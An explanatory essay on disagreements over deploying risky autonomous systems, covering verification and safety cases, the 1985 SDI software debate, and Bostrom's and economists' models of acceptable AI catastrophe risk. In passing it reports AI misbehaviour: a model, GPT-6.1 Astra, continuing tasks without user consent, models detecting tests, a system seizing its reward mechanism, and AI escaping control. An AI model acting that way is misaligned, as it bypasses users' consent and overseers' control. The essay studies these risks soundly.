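# How AI researchers disagree about accepting the risks of high-stakes autonomous systems

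## The question that divides researchers

A high-stakes autonomous system is one that acts without step-by-step human approval and whose failure could kill people or cause large, hard-to-reverse harm. Examples include driverless cars, automated missile defence, and AI models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. These systems are useful, but nobody can show before they go into use that they will not fail. Researchers who agree on this still disagree about what to do. Some would deploy the systems anyway, and some would refuse. Others would rely on tests because they think proof is out of reach, or expect engineers to repair faults as they appear.

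The definition is narrower than the one engineers usually use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the standard term "safety-critical" to any system whose failure could kill people, destroy significant property or damage the environment. That includes chemical plants and, they argue, the most capable AI models in some uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents pose heightened risks because their autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

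The three examples differ in how bad the worst case is and in whether anyone can correct an error afterwards. A bad decision by a driverless car can kill the people in and around it, but the maker can change the software before many more crashes happen. This limits the damage unless one fault affects a whole fleet at once. Automated missile defence would have to find and hit warheads within minutes, and a failure in its first real use could leave cities destroyed and no later chance to correct the system.

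A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is harder to classify when it acts as an agent. Many of its errors are small, such as a deleted file or flawed code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the extreme case, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Whether an error can be corrected depends partly on how the model is released. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the internal rulebook of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, includes harm that would be severe and "instantaneous or irremediable" in its criteria for giving a capability priority.

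The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a failure rate known from a component's long, well-documented use with an expert's estimate for a new type of component. For most high-stakes autonomous systems, only an estimate is available at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes further problems with frontier models: new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, some models can tell a test from real use, and developers cannot give robust, quantifiable assurance that a model will not behave harmfully. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

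### The vocabulary of the dispute

A *specification* states exactly what a system must and must not do, and people judge a proof or a test against it. The rule "stop at a red light" is fairly easy to write down exactly, but "never harm a person" is not. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a formal version of the second rule would need definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to formalise in general. If a car brakes hard to spare a pedestrian and the car behind runs into it, an engineer who wants a complete specification has to decide which car caused the harm.

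*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written specification. A working example is seL4, the kernel (innermost program) of an operating system. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what the specification states, and they report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. They still run tests, partly to check whether the specification describes what they wanted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof assumes working hardware and about 1,200 lines of correct start-up code. A cosmic ray that altered the memory would void the proof's predictions.

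Applying this method to an AI system that acts in the open world also requires what Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect everything around it. A car's surroundings include pedestrians, whereas a kernel's are a processor and some memory.

*Empirical testing* means running a system on chosen or sampled cases and using the results to infer how it will behave in use. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, provided the roads and other drivers stay as they were during the test.

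A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both proofs and tests can serve as evidence in it. Suppose a car detects pedestrians by camera and by laser, and each sensor misses at most one in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that two redundant parts, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Laying out the argument this way lets a critic see that it depends on independence and object that fog could blind both sensors at once, in which case the multiplication no longer holds.

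Feakins and colleagues stress that such an argument should cover the whole life of a system. Engineers regard an aircraft as safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are one step among many. They complain that safety cases for frontier AI have mostly been made at release, on the grounds that the developer could find nothing wrong. Methods from older industries are hard to apply to AI in any case. Aviation and nuclear engineers work with clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes modern AI as the opposite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats a safety case of that rigour as an aspiration.

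A *technical fix* is an engineering change that removes a hazard without changing who may build or use the system. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning pioneer who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, has offered one for AI-driven manipulation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) records his view that everyone will have a personal AI assistant, which will block persuasive attacks much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. A licence for developers is not a technical fix, because it changes who may build the system.

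*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In a small example of misalignment, OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Astra carried on with tasks during internal tests without first checking that the user agreed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A correct specification does not guarantee alignment. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system whose training rewards human approval might maximise the reward by taking over the mechanism that delivers it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an argument by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

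### Four answers to three questions

One answer to the shared problem is risk acceptance, which means deploying a system despite a known chance of serious harm because the decision-makers judge the expected benefit to be greater. In the simplest version, they multiply the probability of each harm by its size, add up the results, and deploy if the expected benefit exceeds the total.

Another response is to refuse to accept the risk. People who refuse assume, openly or not, a tolerable-risk threshold, meaning a probability of harm above which nobody may use the system. They may refuse without believing that the risk is high, because nobody has shown it to be low. Their dispute with people who accept the risk is therefore often about who has the burden of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues put that burden on developers once a system passes certain levels of risk or capability.

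Researchers who accept the risks and those who refuse them disagree about how much risk is tolerable. This disagreement can be hard to see because "risk" has more than one meaning. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists among its technical meanings both the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation, which is probability multiplied by severity. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expectation as the certain death of one person, namely one death. Someone who decides by expectation treats the two alike, while someone who thinks a society must above all avoid catastrophes does not.

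A third group would rely on tests instead of proofs. Its members hold that formal verification fails on complex systems, because nobody can write the full specification or model the surroundings, and that well-designed tests are the best evidence available. This view concerns what counts as evidence, and leaves open how good the test results have to be before anyone deploys a system. Dalrymple and colleagues also focus on evidence, but argue that tests alone cannot give the assurance that the most dangerous systems call for.

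Researchers who expect a fix think engineers can find and repair faults before they do serious damage. They tend to favour iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages so that developers can correct the faults of one release before the next. Repair may well be fast enough for driverless cars, but there is little reason to expect this for missile defence, where the first serious failure could leave no chance to fix the system.

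Because these are separate questions, one person can hold several of the answers at once. An engineer might think that testing is the only practical source of evidence, that tests of a certain system can never resemble its real use closely enough, and that the system therefore should not be deployed. A colleague might share her opinion of the tests, expect a quick fix for whatever they miss, and accept the remaining risk. The questions affect one another, since fast repair reduces the expected harm and poor evidence makes the probability of harm harder to estimate, but answering one does not settle the others.

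Organisations also combine the answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. The company says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It still releases frontier models. The question of whether OpenAI "accepts the risk" therefore covers several decisions.

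### Facts and values

Researchers disagree partly about what a system does now, what it will be able to do, and what causes it to fail. Evidence could in principle settle these factual questions. The rest of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a benefit is worth and who may expose whom to danger, and more data may not narrow it.

Koçak and colleagues sort disagreements more finely, into five kinds, each with its own remedy. Collecting data can clear up disputes about current facts, accumulating evidence bears on disputes about forecasts, and research can narrow disputes about causes. People who define terms differently need to translate between their definitions, and people who disagree about what is desirable need to negotiate or find a new way to frame the issue.

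Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so they disagree here about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone could recover from a failure, rather than about values. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, with countermeasures following each advance as they have in the past. Yampolskiy regards permanent control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as impossible. He expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he thinks an existential failure allows no second chance.

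In the wider set of podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, arguments over existential risk were likewise mainly about causes and forecasts. That result deserves some caution because language models sorted the arguments and often had to infer values that speakers left unstated. Podcast guests are also a select group among people with opinions on AI.

Deciding whether to accept a risk still requires a value judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", and no measurement can establish what is acceptable. Hansson (2005) finds a value judgement even in the word "risk". A tourist speaks of the risk of rain, while a farmer in a drought speaks of the chance of it.

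Researchers may also disagree about the role of consent. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, asks who should define and evaluate a risk, and when it is ethical to impose one on a society. She separates risks that people mostly choose, such as a fatty diet, from risks that others impose on them. A driverless car's passengers chose to ride in it, but it also endangers pedestrians who had no such choice. Two researchers who agree on the car's failure rate may still disagree about what its maker owes those pedestrians.

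In September 2026 OpenAI raised both kinds of question in a single sentence about fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop better AI systems without people in charge. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said the decision should rest on whether people can stay in control and on democratic choices by a public that understands the benefits and risks. Researchers can investigate whether people are able to preserve control, but the choices belong to whoever has the right to make them.

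Survey questions often combine factual claims with value judgements. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is a factual claim. He also asked whether AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. Two experts may both reject that statement, one because she expects AGI within a few years and the other because he expects it in fifty but thinks that is a short time to prepare.

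## The 1985 dispute over missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars. Its planners had in mind a network of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The software running the battle would have to detect an attack, work out where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

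The defence would have very little time to act. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, the programme's own panel on computing, sets out the stages of a missile's flight. The engines burn for several minutes, during which the missile is easy to see and fairly fragile. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys among them, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to stop them comes as they re-enter the atmosphere and may last 40 seconds. People could perhaps decide whether to switch the defence on, but they could not direct individual shots.

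David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from that panel on 28 June 1985, enclosing eight short essays arguing that nobody could trust the software. Mohr (1985) reported the resignation two weeks later in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. Parnas was an unlikely opponent because he had helped develop the software of the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, still advised the Navy, and said he had no objection to weapons development in general.

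### Parnas's argument

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. An engineer who has tested a beam under ten tonnes and under twelve can be fairly sure how it will behave under eleven, because small changes in load cause small changes in bending. But a program that handles 500 targets and 600 targets can still fail at 550 if that number triggers a faulty branch of the code. A large program also has far too many possible states to test them all. Computer hardware has a great many states too, but it consists mostly of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively.

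Useful software still exists, Parnas argues, because programming is "a trial and error craft". Programmers write something, test it, correct it, and release it once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management. Users then find the remaining errors. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make corrections, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

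Missile-defence software could not go through either part of this process. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it, and in a real one, the war would be over before anyone could find and fix a bug.

The software would rely on assumptions about its targets, such as how a decoy looks to a sensor, and the Soviet Union could make some of these false on the day of battle. It could also destroy satellites or jam the links between them. Engineers know how to write programs that keep working when parts fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under certain conditions, none of which held for SDI: engineers could predict failures from past experience, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

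Parnas then went through the proposed remedies. One was to prove the program correct, an idea that computer scientists were also arguing about more widely. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks, while a common estimate for SDI was about 10 million lines. His objection is weaker now, because the seL4 proof covers a program more than 20 times as long as those. Still, that program is only about a thousandth of the size estimated for SDI.

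His other objection to proofs applied to programs of any size. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle whose terms the enemy would choose. If the specification required the program to treat warm objects as warheads, and Soviet engineers put heaters in their decoys, a program proved correct would waste its shots on the decoys. Parnas also knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

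Parnas also doubted that artificial intelligence could solve SDI's software problems. He respected some work on problems that had previously needed human intelligence, but found no special technique in it that SDI could use. He distrusted the rule-based programs of the time, which imitated human experts' rules of thumb. Programmers added a rule whenever they met a case that the old rules did not cover, which produced programs that nobody understood well. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, which would leave no experts to imitate for that part of the problem. Today's models learn from data instead of hand-written rules, so his criticism of how the rules were written does not apply to them, but his complaint about unpredictable failure does.

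Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, would not help people who had no specification they could trust. Parnas had first-hand experience with the alternative, better methods for human programmers. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing real-time program with the best academic methods, as a demonstration. Everyone expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them. They worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

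The argument shows that nobody would have good grounds for trusting the software before the one time it mattered, but it leaves open whether the software would fail. This conclusion is narrower than the newspaper's headline or Parnas's own description of the software as "unattainable".

### A defence that could be tested in parts

The rest of the panel met for 17 days that summer and reported in December. The Eastport Study Group concluded that the necessary hardware and software were achievable with technologies that "could be developed within the next several years". But its members conceded much of Parnas's case. They wrote that the software would certainly contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of a war. They expected no "magic bullet", and did not think that program proofs, AI or automatic programming would be sufficient. They judged most of the contractors' proposed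 designs infeasible because these required overly sophisticated software and could not be tested adequately.

The panel proposed redesigning the whole defence to make the software manageable. The contractors had chosen sensors and weapons first and left the software for later. They had also closely followed a model from an earlier government study, the Fletcher report, in which every part of the system would share the same information about every target. The panel preferred small "battle groups" of satellites that could fight largely by themselves, under a loose chain of command.

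This design appealed to the panel because small tests could be used to predict how the whole defence would perform. Planners reason this way about missiles. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expect about 80% of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. The design would waste some ammunition, since two satellites that do not coordinate may fire at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, independent satellites needed only about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones, or about 1,200 shots to stop an attack that would otherwise take 1,000.

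The panel admitted that some coordination would still be needed. While the warheads coasted through space, the system would have to work out where each was going and set priorities so that no one area received too many warheads. This software would be hard to test except in simulation. It was also an important part of the defence because, by the panel's figures, only about 10% of the orbiting weapons could reach missiles launched from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres while the missiles' engines burned, compared with 30 to 40% while the warheads coasted.

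Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist who sat on the panel and had once been Parnas's student, went further in a debate at Stanford on 19 December 1985. Dave Caulkins described the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), warning readers that his account might be biased because he belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which opposed SDI. Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher design and proposed doing without a central battle-management system. Each satellite would have its own sensors, weapons and computer. Each could run software from a different supplier, and even the KGB could write some of it. Engineers could then test the satellites one at a time.

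Parnas answered that a collection of satellites is still a system, and that the problem was so hard that the satellites would have to share information. He also argued that several layers of defence would make up for one another's mistakes only if they failed independently. In an attack with all of the roughly 9,000 warheads the Soviet Union then had, three layers that each missed one warhead in ten would let through about 9 if they failed independently, but 900 if they all missed the same warheads because one disguise fooled them all.

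The Eastport Study Group therefore had a real answer to the testing problem, but it works only if the satellites fail independently, and testing them one at a time cannot establish that. Such tests would not reveal a trick that worked on every satellite at once. The group hoped that using different suppliers would prevent shared mistakes. It also recommended research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, so its members knew that this was an open question.

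### John McCarthy's drafts

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and an early advocate of proving programs correct, thought the critics were wrong about computer science. Much of his case survives in drafts among his archived computer files. In *Computing for SDI* (file dated 28 July 1985), he denied that any law of computer science rules out reliable programs, even programs that nobody can test in wartime. He believed that "a determined effort by first class people has excellent chances of success".

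He said programmers could simulate battles more demanding than any real one, and could also prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs. There would be time to improve these techniques, if necessary, while other engineers developed the weapons. He added that the attacker's devices for getting past the defence would also need software that was hard to debug.

McCarthy (1985) cited the telephone network as a precedent. In a draft letter dated 31 July, he wrote that AT&T's switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and that it worked from the moment AT&T turned it on. Three days earlier he had written that the same program was about as long as the 10 million instructions expected for SDI, so the figures deserve some caution.

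Readers of the Arms-Discussion Digest argued about the comparison with the telephone system. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto thought the telephone system might well be more complex than any battle-management system. He also pointed out that it had worked for many years before it relied much on software, which gave its programmers the kind of experience that Parnas said SDI lacked. Barry Shein of Boston University passed on a friend's stories from Bell about large failures that hardly anyone noticed, because callers who lost a connection dialled again. A missile defence would get no second try, and unlike the telephone network, it would face an opponent trying to defeat it. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, later compared SDI with telephone switching, chess programs, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. Only SDI had all six properties that he thought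 made design and testing harder, including an intelligent adversary and starting conditions outside the designers' control.

McCarthy had a stronger case against other critics. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), from a file dated 7 August, he replied to Anthony Ralston, whom the journal *Science* had quoted as seeing no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code. McCarthy was right that no principle sets such a limit. But Parnas had said that his argument did not depend on the size of the program, so a larger program that worked would not refute it. And even if no law rules out reliable software, that is no reason to trust a particular program. Both men argued from the fact that the requirements were unknown. McCarthy concluded that nobody could call the task impossible while that was so, and Parnas concluded that nobody could trust the result.

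It is unclear how much of this McCarthy published in that form. The July letter has no addressee, and the earlier file includes notes for revisions and the addresses of Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson. He did write to three members of Congress, and *RISKS-1.10* (1985) lists an item headed "SDI" under his name in its contents. That was the 12 September issue of RISKS Digest, an electronic newsletter on the dangers of computer systems. The drafts are good evidence of his reasoning that summer, but he may have softened the wording before sending anything.

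Each side also questioned the other's motives. McCarthy wrote that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none of them had built real battle-management software. McCarthy's charge does not fit Parnas well, given his years of military work. The panel's financial interest does not make its design wrong.

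### Whether an imperfect defence was worth having

Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech, chaired the Stanford debate and opened it by asking what people meant by the words in "Can it work?", including "work". Much of the dispute depended on the answer. Reagan had asked for a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Parnas judged the software by that standard. A system that let 900 of 9,000 warheads through would fail that test completely.

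Several supporters had a lower standard in mind. The Eastport Study Group did not expect the first deployments to be "near-perfect", and valued them mainly for making Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. McCarthy noted in *Computing for SDI* that deterrence does not require perfection. Major Simon Worden, the science adviser to the head of the SDI office, said at Stanford that destroying a warhead had to cost less than the countermeasures or extra missiles with which the Soviet Union could respond. His office thought that the defence had roughly a tenfold advantage. Design work had only just begun, so this figure cannot have been more than a rough guess.

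Parnas replied that an untrustworthy defence could leave the United States worse off. He argued that Americans would not rely on it, so they would keep their nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that it worked and would act on that assumption in ways that were bad for the United States. This is a forecast about how governments behave, which his expertise in software does not settle. An imperfect defence might well make a surprise attack less attractive and still provoke the other side into building more missiles. Anyone who favours deploying it has to judge which effect is larger, and better software testing would not help them do so.

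### The public dispute

The software problem had reached the press before Parnas resigned. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jon Jacky says he believes his June 1985 article in The Atlantic was the first in a popular publication to explain it. After the resignation, Commander James Offutt, an official in the SDI office, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. He added that SDI was a research programme meant to find better ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

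Later that year CPSR sponsored a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet the computing requirements of Star Wars. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist known for his criticism of AI, argued against Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had stayed on the panel. Seitz presented the panel's hierarchical design. When Cohen pointed to the space shuttle as a large program that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but a president cannot telephone Moscow to delay a war. The audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, mentioned the planners' hope for "a consistent distributed database", because keeping many separate computers in agreement is notoriously hard.

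Bowyer, who built a university course around the recording, sums up the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thinks Parnas won on the technical question. His account seems fair to the two talks, but less fair to the panel's written report, which discusses testing at length and describes a design the panel chose partly to make testing possible.

The argument also reached Congress. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, a newspaper report, describes Parnas facing Cohen and Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of Bell Laboratories, before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Parnas told the senators that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs as well as centralised ones, and Cohen and Buchsbaum vigorously disagreed. According to Mohr, Congress had already cut $400 million from the previous year's request for the programme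 and would probably cut at least $700 million in 1985, but he does not link the cuts to software.

University researchers also disagreed about whether to accept SDI money. Researchers at several American universities signed pledges to refuse it, and *Star Wars on campus* (Becker, 1985) describes the slogan "No Star Wars here, Harold" scrawled across a plaza at the University of Michigan. But some of Parnas's colleagues told him that they knew the software could not be built and wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. In his eighth essay, Parnas replied by asking whether it was honest to take money that the public had granted in the hope of a working defence. He also argued that the Defense Department was bad at choosing software research.

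### What became of the programme

The Eastport members had been optimistic only on the condition that the software and the rest of the defence were designed together. Two years later, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1987), an audit for Congress, found little progress in integrating the two. It also found that 47% of the relevant programme's planned research, by value, lacked approval. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) still described the computer and communications network as a future challenge.

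The United States never built the system, so nobody tested Parnas's prediction that the software would fail in battle or the panel's prediction that a decentralised defence could pass its tests part by part. Even a finished system would have left much of the question open if no attack had come, because years of peace would have revealed little about the software. The defence might have deterred an attack, or nobody might have intended one.

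Some of Reagan's supporters say that SDI succeeded anyway, because the Soviet Union damaged itself trying to respond. Bowyer mentions this view to show that a programme's political value is separate from whether its software can be trusted. The value of an unreliable defence came up again in 2001, when George W. Bush's government was planning a new missile defence. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that the United States would probably deploy some systems before testing was complete. He thought that even a defence that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate to launch a missile.

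## The case for accepting the risk

Rumsfeld was comparing an unreliable missile defence with no defence at all. Researchers who would accept the risks of AI usually reason in a similar way, conceding that a system may fail badly but arguing that people also die without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied this reasoning to superintelligence, which he thinks could kill everybody.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, which critics often compare it to, because a patient who declines the operation dies of the disease, while a person who declines to play roulette goes on living. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence doing what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

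### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Let L0 be the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence, L1 the number they can expect if the launch goes well, and x the chance that launching kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people (1 − x) × L1 expected years, so it is better for life expectancy if (1 − x) × L1 > L0, or equivalently, if x < 1 − L0/L1.

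Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L1, he assumes new medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). The limit on x is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This result depends heavily on L1. If superintelligence only doubled people's remaining years to 80, the limit would be 50%. If it added only a tenth, for a total of 44 years, the limit would be about 9%. Better lives also raise the limit. With 60 years the limit is 33%, but if those years were twice as good as today's, they would count as 120 and the limit would be 67%.

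In *The go/no-go model is not meant to show*, a comment replying to a reader, Bostrom wrote that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, under the stated assumptions. He does not offer 97% as an acceptable risk. He has also said he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. I suspect most people who find 97% absurd accept the arithmetic but doubt that anyone will live for 1,400 years, or think life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise.

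### When to launch

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. Waiting for the first year cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but they had only an even chance of surviving a launch, so their deaths offset only about 1.25 points of that gain and waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years the risk is down to 32% and the two effects balance, so any further delay would lower life expectancy.

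His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. The starting risk does not appear in this formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not how much risk they should accept when they launch.

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, less than two years is enough to bring it down to about 1%.

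One reader worried that people following such a model would never launch, because each year they would decide to wait a few more years. This does not happen in Bostrom's equations, since the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it. But he thinks it could happen in practice, for example if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

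The later models add several complications:

- **Discounting.** Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, and most of the 1,400 years are in the distant future. Bostrom's formula with a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to 44%. In the example above, the best delay rises from about nine years to about 15, and the risk at launch falls to 23%. If life after the launch would be much better, though, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.
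- **Diminishing value of extra years.** Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a fairly mild adjustment from health economics. On its own, it would lower the limit of 97% only to about 93%.
- **Faster safety progress once the system exists.** Researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. The best plan in many of his scenarios is to pause for a few months or years at this stage. In some, it is also best to reach the stage sooner than would otherwise happen.
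- **Tests.** Here nobody knows the system's true risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. The tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they do help to identify terrible systems. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and to wait after failures.

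Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could push work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is more abrupt when the pause ends.

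The advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launch depends on a burst of safety progress during the pause, which is an assumption about systems that nobody has yet studied. Bostrom also assumes in his models that the catastrophe would happen at launch. He allows ordinary death rates to rise during the pause, but he doesn't allow for the system escaping its developers and killing everyone in that time. If it could, the period just after its creation might be one of the most dangerous, and there would be less reason to reach it early.

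### What economists' models add

Economists have mostly asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. Their answers depend on how quickly the well-being gained from extra money shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If risk aversion is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

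Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. In his model, people should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here 10, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 in the United States, where consumption per person is about $40,000 and policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000.

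The value of life rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it starts at 6 and reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The total chance of extinction over those years is about one in three. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, already below the starting value of life, so people should never start. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up", so the example shows how sensitive the answer is to them.

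With a risk aversion of 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. On Jones's scale, the average American today has a well-being of 6, and the ceiling is 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a one-off gamble over staying at today's level only if the chance of extinction was below one in seven, or about 14%.

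Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. (A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and AI-driven growth of perhaps 30% with some chance of immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45% under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. (The paper's text misprints 0.28% as 0.0028%.) Even 0.001% is well above the limit that the AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed.

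Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion above 1, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and that if nobody can remove the extinction risk entirely, it may be better not to build the technology.

It is odd that a risk aversion of 2 gives such different results in the two papers. The main reason seems to be how close to the ceiling each paper places people today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Working backwards from their published limits, today's consumption must be about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like a sum in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. At that level people have almost nothing left to gain from growth. Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the poorest countries. Using 50 instead of 47,000 in the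 same equations changes the limits considerably:

| Risk aversion | Limit in Growiec and Prettner | Limit if today's consumption is 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

The limit still falls steeply as risk aversion rises, so their qualitative result holds. But the finding that a planner should tolerate almost no risk depends on this choice of scale as well as on risk aversion. They also try a risk aversion of 0.7. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner then accepts any risk short of certainty because the expected benefit is infinite, which is a good reason to distrust the setting. They also warn that nobody knows whether the way individuals trade off consumption over time is much of a guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

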